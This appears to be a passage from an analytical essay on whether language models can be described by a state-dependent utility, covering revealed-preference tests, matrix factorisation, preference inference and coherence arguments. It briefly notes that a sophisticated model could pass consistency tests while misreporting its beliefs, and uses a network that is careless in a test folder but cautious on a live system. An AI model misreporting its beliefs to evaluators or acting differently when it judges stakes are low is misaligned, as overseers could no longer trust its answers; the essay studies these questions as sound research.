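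A model can also exaggerate its beliefs and still pass the conditions. With only two states, the conditions depend on which stated probabilities are equal and which are larger, but not on their exact values. A model that doubled its odds before stating them, so that a belief of 1/2 became 2/3 and a belief of 1/3 became 1/2, would pass both conditions if its real beliefs did. Yamin and colleagues say that passing means only that the data do not refute the stated beliefs, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting.

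One of two further checks for shifts in the models' stated beliefs used a second prompt that asked for the same probability but announced a penalty for squared error, which an honest forecast minimizes. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed considerably more, so if it acts differently under a new wording, the cause could be a change in its beliefs, or at least in the probabilities it states, and not only in its values.

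In the other check, the models gave the probability of a disease before and after learning a further fact about the patient. As with the loan officer's reports, the later probabilities should average out to the earlier one. The models usually missed this average by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies did, and none was consistently better than the others. Lu's method would attribute such a mismatch to utility, so it could find state-dependent values in a model that merely has inconsistent beliefs.

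### What purchases can rule out

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, proposed a test that doesn't require stated beliefs or a formula for utility. The agent has a budget and buys claims, each of which pays $1 if a particular state occurs. The observer records several purchases at different prices and checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain them all. The utility function must make the agent risk-averse or risk-neutral.

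The best purchase meets the same condition as the woman's health insurance:

p(s) · u′(x_s) = λ · price(s)

where u′ is again marginal utility, x_s is the sum the agent will have in state s, and λ is the value of one more dollar in the budget. An example from a 2014 draft of Echenique and Saito's appendix has two states and two purchases.

| Purchase | Price of claim on state 1 | Price of claim on state 2 | Bought for state 1 | Bought for state 2 |
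|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3 | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Second | $1 | $1 | $3 | $4 |

In the first purchase, the agent buys more claims on state 1 than on state 2, even though they cost 1.5 times as much. With diminishing returns, the second dollar can't be worth more than the first, so the agent must think state 1 is at least 1.5 times as likely as state 2. In the second purchase, the prices are equal and the agent buys more claims on state 2, so it must think state 1 is no more likely than state 2. No pair of probabilities meets both requirements, so the agent fails the test.

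But the agent may value money differently in the two states. Suppose it thinks the states are equally likely. In state 1 its marginal utility of money is 3 at $2 and 1 at $3, and in state 2 it is 2 at $1 and 1 at $4. The ratio of marginal utilities is then 3 to 2 at the first purchase and 1 to 1 at the second, which matches the prices. Someone who badly needs about two dollars in state 1 and has much less use for a third might have values like these. Failing the first test does not make the agent irrational, just as Mr Smith was not irrational for becoming cautious as a widower.

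Echenique and Saito state the general test as a condition on pairs of payoffs, taken from any of the purchases. In every pair the first payoff must be larger than the second. Each state, and each purchase, must appear as often among the first payoffs as among the second, so that the unknown probabilities and the values of λ cancel. For every such list of pairs, the rule is that

Π_i [price of the first claim in pair i / price of the second claim in pair i] ≤ 1

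In the example, the first purchase gives one pair, the $2 for state 1 and the $1 for state 2. The second purchase gives the other pair, the $4 for state 2 and the $3 for state 1. The product is 3/2 × 1/1 = 1.5, so the agent breaks the rule. They prove that a set of purchases satisfies the rule if and only if some probabilities and some utility with diminishing returns explain it, and they give an efficient algorithm for checking this.

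The weaker test, for state-dependent utility, applies the same rule, but only to pairs in which both payoffs belong to the same state, so the observer never has to compare a dollar in one state with a dollar in another. The agent in the example passes this test. It bought more for both states the second time, so no list of such pairs includes each purchase equally often on both sides.

An agent can fail this test too. Suppose a claim to $1 costs $2 for state 1 and $1 for state 2, and the agent buys $3 for state 1 and $1 for state 2. Later, both claims cost $1, and it buys $2 for state 1 and $5 for state 2. The claim on state 1 has become relatively cheaper, but the agent now buys less for state 1 and more for state 2. The first purchase implies that a further dollar in state 1 was worth twice as much to the agent as one in state 2. With diminishing returns, it should now be worth at least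 twice as much, but the second purchase implies that the two are worth the same. No combination of probabilities and state-dependent utility with diminishing returns can explain both purchases. Still, the agent hasn't obviously contradicted itself, because it couldn't have afforded the second combination the first time.

Even an agent that fails both tests can be rational. In another of Echenique and Saito's examples, the tenth dollar is worth twice as much to the agent as any other, as it might be to someone who needs $10 for a ticket. The agent has fixed probabilities and maximizes its expected utility, but its purchases fail both tests because its utility does not have diminishing returns throughout.

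The more likely reasons for a network to fail the weaker test are that it chose carelessly or that something changed between the purchases. But Echenique and Saito remark that any set of purchases could be explained if the agent could have new probabilities for each one. Andrews describes a later measure, by Echenique and colleagues (2023), of how large a change is needed to fit the data. The observer may adjust the agent's beliefs, the prices, or the weights on utility in each state from one purchase to the next, and the smallest adjustment that makes the data fit is the same for all three.

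The first example shows why this doesn't help distinguish beliefs from values. The purchases in the table would fit an agent that values a dollar equally in both states, but thinks state 1 is 1.5 times as likely as state 2 the first time and equally likely the second. They would also fit an agent that always thinks the states are equally likely, but values a dollar in state 1 1.5 times as much as a dollar in state 2 the first time and equally the second. If the second prompt had mentioned a different setting, no revealed-preference test could show whether the agent's beliefs or its values had changed.

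### Running the purchase tests on models

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models, but reports no experiment. The tests need no answer key because they only compare a model's answers with each other. Researchers can also ask a model many more questions than they can ask a human volunteer. The first test checks whether a model's stated probabilities would let someone construct a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The second checks whether its spending on goods at different prices could come from any utility function, and the third is Echenique and Saito's test.

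Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1 in every domain, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that these tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes consistency easier. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its consistency on a similar test. This suggests that context can affect how well a single utility function fits a model's choices, as well as which one fits best.

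By contrast, Andrews found no published tests of the third kind on a language model. To make such a test more useful, he suggests a graded score. Before comparing the payoffs in each pair, the observer multiplies the larger by a number e between 0 and 1, and the score is the largest e at which the purchases pass. In the example with two purchases, the score is 0.75, because 0.75 × $4 is no longer more than $3 and the pair that caused the failure is dropped. A small violation therefore lowers the score only slightly, whereas the original test treats all violations the same.

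Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of test questions, since a forecaster and an investor need not agree. He also recommends rewording the same problem and counting any resulting inconsistency against the model. These recommendations fit the conditions for rewriting gated weights as a state-dependent utility, which allow weights to change with the facts but not with the wording alone. But a model could pass the tests in every role and still have no sensible way of weighing one role's concerns against another's.

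Purchases could also test whether a network's values in different contexts fit a state-dependent utility, if the experimenter treated the contexts as the states. Before the network learned whether it would work in the test folder or the live system, the experimenter could ask it to divide a budget between protecting the files in each, at various prices. If its purchases passed the test for state-dependent utility, a single utility function would cover both contexts. To learn whether the network valued the live system's files more, the experimenter would also have to tell it how often each context would come up, and have some reason to think it believed the figure.

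## What the state-dependent description leaves out

A network that weights its values by context can make the same choices as an agent with one state-dependent utility, U(x, s). We can write that utility as a table with a row for each context and a column for each outcome. The table is enough to calculate the network's choices in every context it covers, but not to determine which values the network has, what it would do in a context without a row, which of its choices are mistakes, or how further training would change it. Some critics go further and argue that a utility function can fit any behaviour.

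### Different values behind the same table

The network that runs scripts in a test folder and a live system has this table for two of its outcomes.

| Context | Task finished, files damaged | Task unfinished, files intact |
|---|---|---|
| Test folder | 1 | 0.5 |
| Live system | 1 | 4 |

Let W hold the weights, with a row for each context and a column for each value, and let V hold the values, with a row for each value and a column for each outcome. Then U = W · V, because each entry of U adds up weight times score over all the values. For any matrix M that has an inverse,

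U = W · V = (W · M) · (M⁻¹ · V)

so W · M and M⁻¹ · V are another set of weights and values with the same table. Two different networks could therefore lie behind the four numbers above.

| Network | Its values | Weights in the test folder | Weights in the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting | Finished tasks; intact files | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 4 |
| Switching | Careful work, which scores a finished task at 1 and intact files at 0.5; file protection, which scores only intact files, at 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 3.5 |

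The adjusting network values intact files everywhere, but eight times as much in the live system as in the test folder. The switching network has a constant value for careful work and a separate protective value that is inactive in the test folder, a structure closer to what shard theory describes. In the live system, both networks value intact files at 4, which for the switching network is 1 × 0.5 + 3.5 × 1.

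Forbidding negative numbers narrows the options but doesn't decide between the two networks, because all their weights and scores are zero or positive. If the weights can't be negative, the worth of intact files relative to a finished task must lie between the two values' ratios. The table has ratios of 0.5 and 4, so one value must score intact files at no more than half a finished task, and the other must score them at four times a finished task or more. But if the scores can be negative, the table also fits a network in which one value favors finishing tasks and *damaging* files, with scores of 1 and −1. The other value in that network would be protective, with weights of 1.5 and 5.

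Mathematicians study this problem as non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits data into parts that are added together and never subtracted. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a factorisation as identified if any other factorisation of the same data differs from it only in the order and scale of the parts. One condition that guarantees this is separability, known in the analysis of satellite-style images as the pure-pixel assumption. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), it requires that for each material in the image, some pixel contains only that material.

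For a gated network, separability of the weights would mean that each value has some context in which it alone is active. Separability of the scores would mean that each value has some outcome that it alone gives a nonzero score. If both hold, the table determines the values. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes this requirement as rather strong and not met by most data sets. A looser condition, that the weights and the scores both be "sufficiently scattered", is also enough, but it only helps with three or more values, because with two it reduces to separability.

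*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) reports that one factor usually meets the looser condition because it contains many zeros, while the other often does not. Gated networks may well follow the same pattern. If shards are mostly inactive, contexts that activate only one of them are plausible. Outcomes that matter to only one shard seem rarer, since eating a doughnut affects both a shard for eating doughnuts and a shard for being thin.

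Analysts often choose among the remaining factorisations with a further rule, such as preferring the parts that span the smallest volume. Here that rule would pick the two rows of the table, giving a test-folder value and a live-system value that are each active in only one context. This third account of the network would come from the rule, not the data.

Predicting choices within the contexts in the table doesn't require knowing the parts. Researchers who do want to know them can look inside the network, which is a promising approach. But when researchers edited the maze network, they found channels that seemed to carry both a goal's location and part of its weight, so a network's internal parts may not match anyone's list of values.

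### Contexts that have no row yet

Suppose the network now works in a staging copy, where a few colleagues rely on the files. The table has no row for this context, but a gate computes weights for any context it receives.

Let z measure how much people rely on the files, with 0 for the test folder, 0.5 for the staging copy and 1 for the live system. Suppose the adjusting network's gate multiplies the weight on intact files by 8 for each unit of z, so the weight is 0.5 × 8^z. Suppose the switching network's gate gives file protection a weight of 3.5z, so intact files are worth 0.5 + 3.5z in total.

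| Context | z | Worth of intact files, adjusting network | Worth of intact files, switching network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test folder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staging copy | 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Live system | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hospital records | 2 | 32 | 7.5 |

With the same odds of success as before, running the script is better than asking a person only if intact files are worth less than 2. In the staging copy, the adjusting network therefore runs the script and the switching network asks, although an observer could not have told the two networks apart in either original context.

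The best reply is that U is by definition a function of every state, so each network has its own complete U, and the two functions just happen to agree on the rows we saw. This is correct, and it means the observer lacks information that U contains. But the theory of state-dependent utility gives no reason to expect one row to resemble another, so the observer must know the gate or guess its form to fill in the missing row.

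The gated formula does add a prediction, whichever values we read into it. If the network has only two values, every row of the table is a weighted sum of the same two rows. A third outcome, in which the task is finished and the files are intact, is worth 1.5 in the test folder and 5 in the live system, the sum of the other two entries each time. If those two entries are 1 and 2 in a new context, we can predict that the third is 3. With 50 outcomes and two values, measuring two suitable entries in a new row would let us predict the other 48. An unrestricted state-dependent utility would allow any numbers there. The prediction applies to both the adjusting and the switching network, and it could turn out to be false.

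### Mistakes that look like values

The network's choices might also include errors. If it runs risky scripts in the test folder because it doesn't check them there, it may still value the files just as much. The state-dependent description assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and such an agent never makes this kind of error, so the description has to represent the failure to check as a lower value on test files.

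Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. An agent's policy is what it does in every situation. A "planner" turns a reward function, which describes numerically what the agent wants, into a policy. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

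Here are five pairs that fit a network that runs the script in the test folder and asks first in the live system.

| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Intact files, much more in the live system | It picks the best option. |
| Intact files, equally in both places | It picks the best option, but treats every script in a test folder as safe. |
| To do exactly what it does | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward. |
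| To avoid doing exactly what it does | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine. |

The last three are Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" pairs. The paper's main result is that the usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits on its reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The resulting degenerate pair is therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A similar step shows that if a pair fits, then the opposite reward with a planner that minimizes where the original maximized also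 fits and is about as simple.

They also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable for a person is much more complex, because it must record the person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the theorems assume a programming language that can express the steps above briefly. The true pair could be the shortest in a language built for that purpose. These gaps seem minor, since nobody knows how to build such a language without already knowing the true pair.

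Observing the agent in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity about its values, because different values paired with a strange enough planner can fit its behaviour in all of them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can remove most of the ambiguity this way because it assumes the agent is optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One might treat a network's choice as a mistake if the network reverses it when given more time to reason. If the carelessness disappears with more time, we would then attribute it to the planner rather than the values. This assumption is sensible but not neutral, because the extra reasoning becomes part of the network's context and may change the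 weights on its values as well as correct its errors.

Later work studied what remains uncertain about the reward once the planner is known. Under the definition in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a behavioural model determines the reward "up to" a set of changes if two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when one of those changes turns the first into the second.

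*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the set of reward functions consistent with an agent's behavior for three common planners. If the agent chooses better options more often, following the exponential formula Helzner used, two kinds of change to the reward function leave its behavior the same.

- **Potential shaping.** We can add γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the agent's discount on the future. With no discounting, this could mean paying a robot 5 for entering a room and charging it 5 for leaving. If it always ends up outside, the payments cancel.
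- **Redistribution over next states.** We can move reward between the possible results of an action, provided that the action's average reward stays the same. If a script spares the files with probability 0.8, a reward of 10 for intact files is worth 8 on average, and so is a flat reward of 8 for running the script.

If an agent always takes the best option, more changes to the description fit its behavior, because its choices never show how much better that option was. Changing the odds in the script example reduces the ambiguity. If a safer script spares the files with probability 0.95, a network that values keeping the files assigns 9.5 to running it, while a network that places a fixed value on running scripts still assigns 8. Drèze relied on a similar comparison between different odds.

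*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) places sources of data and uses of a reward in a single ordering, based on which differences between rewards have no effect on each. Ambiguity left by the data is harmless for a given use if it doesn't affect that use. For example, the unknown scale of a context's row doesn't matter for predicting choices within that context, but it does matter for dividing a budget between contexts. These results seem to me the most useful answer to the problem of error so far, although they hold only for an observer who has the right planner.

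### What training and reflection change

Training changes the table by adjusting the numbers inside the network that determine its gate and its values. Suppose engineers train the network in the test folder until it treats intact files there as worth 1 instead of 0.5. Intact files in the live system were worth 4 before this training, and their worth afterward depends on what the training altered.

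| What the training altered | Test folder | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's setting for the test folder only | 1 | 4 |
| The switching network's score for intact files under careful work, from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| The adjusting network's score for intact files, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 8 |

Editing raises the same difficulty. If engineers delete the adjusting network's value for intact files, it no longer values them anywhere, whereas if they delete the switching network's file protection, it still values intact files at 0.5 in both places. The original table was the same for both networks, so the engineers could not have predicted this difference from it.

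The state-dependent description doesn't predict how a network's values will change. A defender can say that it was never meant to, and that economists also take people's tastes as given and start again with a new utility function when the tastes change. This is fair, but people who train networks change them constantly, so they need those predictions more than anything else the description could give them.

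Reflection poses a subtler problem because an agent can learn about its own values without retraining. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that standard decision theory covers uncertainty about facts but assumes fixed values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and expect to gain nothing by sharing it instead of fighting over it. After some thought, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds and the baker realizes he wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

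They model this by letting an agent divide an option into more specific ones. With invented numbers, the arborist might value "sharing the orange" at 5 because she thinks two ways of sharing it, worth 9 and 1 to her, are equally likely. Once she can tell them apart, she asks for the one worth 9. Beforehand, she could not expect her valuation of sharing in general to rise or fall, but she could expect to choose better. They prove that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has a positive expected benefit.

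For the network, this would split a column of the table. On reflection, it might divide "files intact" into intact files that somebody needs and intact files that nobody needs. But London and Mohseni's theorem covers agents that add precision to commitments they already endorse, not training that replaces those commitments or experiences that transform a person.

### Does a utility function rule anything out?

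All the losses so far assume that the table at least describes something. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that casts doubt on this. Let h be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

Every agent, even a robot arm that twitches pointlessly all day, maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the action it takes after each history and 0 to any other action. This function is a state-dependent utility that treats each history as a separate state, and it is also the reward in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planner-reward pairs. Shah was responding to the argument that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will make choices that are worse by its own standards,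 so advanced AI must pursue goals. If any behaviour maximizes some utility function, that argument can't show that an AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

In *there are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection to the same argument, which is that it assumes completeness, the axiom that the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person's preferences are incomplete.

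A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the person can avoid any such loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never requires the person to act against their preferences, provided their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming. He hopes that training AI systems to have such gaps could help keep them willing to be shut down.

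Shah fits a utility function to every agent, while Thornley describes agents that no utility function fits. The two objections are compatible because they define outcomes differently. If the outcomes are an egg, an egg with a dollar and an album, no numbers can fit the gap, because the album would have to be worth the same as the egg and the same as the egg with a dollar, which is worth more. If the outcome includes everything the person has been offered and turned down, Shah's construction fits. The table for a gated network uses the first kind of outcome, so it assumes that the network can compare any two outcomes in a given context.

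In the comments on Thornley's post, Shah and Thornley agree on most of the facts. Both accept that an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive must either be representable as maximizing expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. They disagree about how misleading it was to leave out the completeness condition. Shah also says there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but that they are not coherence theorems.

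Meacham and Weisberg argue more broadly, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that theorems such as Savage's can neither explain what beliefs and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility.

### Limits that restore content

The usual reply to the charge of emptiness is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend only on what the agent ends up with, no utility function describes an agent that pays for a series of trades and finishes with the car it started with and less money. But this restriction also excludes agents that care about how things come about, such as whether they kept a promise.

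For a gated network, we can also limit the contexts to a short list of facts. The four conditions for the rewriting then exclude some networks, such as one whose weights change when only the wording changes. If we instead treat every history as a separate context, that network also meets the conditions.

Limiting the number of values has a similar effect. For a network that faces 1,000 contexts and 50 outcomes, an unrestricted table has 50,000 entries. With three values, the weights and scores total 3,150 numbers (1,000 × 3 + 3 × 50), which we could estimate from part of the table and check against the rest. Shah's function does badly on this test because it needs a new entry for each thing the agent does.

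A reply to Shah on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, proposes as a general criterion that a utility description has content only when it is shorter than a mechanical one. This explains why we describe a chess program by its goal of winning and a falling rock by its weight. The mechanical description has to be an account of the parts, though. A program that maximizes the utility function also reproduces the behaviour, and if we counted it as mechanical, the shortest mechanical description could never be much longer than the utility description. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits the criterion further. Brevity may show that an agent is worth describing by its goals, but it can't show whether those goals are the ones we found or their opposites.

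Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all limits on how outcomes are distinguished. He doesn't consider it a defect that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, because we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. In his example, someone prefers x to y and pays to get x, although reason requires her to be indifferent. Broome's limit forbids the theory to distinguish x from y, so it implies that she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts well on an unreasonable desire.

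This seems right about her, but it removes less of the disagreement than it appears to. Schwarz would build predictive models by restricting the utility function, while others restrict the outcomes it applies to, and in both cases the predictions come from the restriction. The claim that a network has a state-dependent utility therefore has very little content until one specifies which contexts, outcomes and values that utility may involve.

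There may also be reasons to expect the restrictions to hold. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues, against Shah, that these arguments still put pressure on an agent to pursue goals, even if they don't strictly forbid other behavior. Training could supply some of the pressure. A network rewarded for results will tend to lose habits that waste resources, such as trading in circles, even if some utility function over histories would justify them. How strong this pressure has been for a given network depends on its training, and no theorem can settle it.

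### One utility beneath the shards, or none

Some followers of shard theory expect a stable utility to emerge from the shifting weights, as Turner did when he imagined shards bargaining until the agent acted as one maximizer. On one version of this view, a person's reactions change with the setting, but a planning process looks for the course of action that best satisfies them overall, and its aim stays the same even as particular habits change. This would explain why people can override an old habit after hearing a good argument, which is hard to account for if the strongest shard always determines behavior.

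The planner must first turn habits into goals, and there is often more than one way to do so. The network's caution in the live system might become a goal of protecting files that people rely on, or a goal of obeying whoever owns the system. Both goals would lead to the same behaviour in the two contexts the network knows, but to different behaviour if the owner orders it to delete files that others need. This process could produce a stable utility, but the shards alone would not determine which one.

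Economists who study constructed preferences hold that people combine their many concerns only when they have to make a choice, with weights that depend on the setting, so no complete ranking exists beforehand. Setting-dependent weights are not enough to establish this, because a single state-dependent utility U can contain all of them, as the rewriting of gated weights shows. Establishing it would require finding choices that no such U can reproduce.

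The philosopher Isaac Levi, as London and Mohseni explain, described how an agent can choose when it has several values and hasn't settled how to weigh them. The agent considers every possible weighting and keeps each act that is best under at least one. If several acts remain, it uses a further value to choose among them.

Suppose a robot scores three cleaning plans on how clean they leave the floors and how quiet they are, but hasn't decided how much each criterion matters. It also values balance, so among the plans that remain, it picks the one with the highest value for the lower of its two scores.

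| Plan | Clean floors | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 10 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep | 4 | 4 |

If the robot can only vacuum or sweep, sweeping is best whenever clean floors have less than 40% of the weight, so both plans remain and the robot sweeps. It also sweeps if the only alternative is to do nothing. But if all three plans are available, the robot rules out sweeping, which scores 4, because either vacuuming or doing nothing scores at least 5 under every weighting. It then picks one of those two.

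No utility function over the three plans can rank sweeping above each alternative and still reject it when both alternatives are available. Yet each of the robot's choices follows from a definite rule and from values that never change. We could write a U for the robot by making the set of available plans part of the state, but that U would leave out the robot's uncertainty about how to weigh its values, which explains all three choices.
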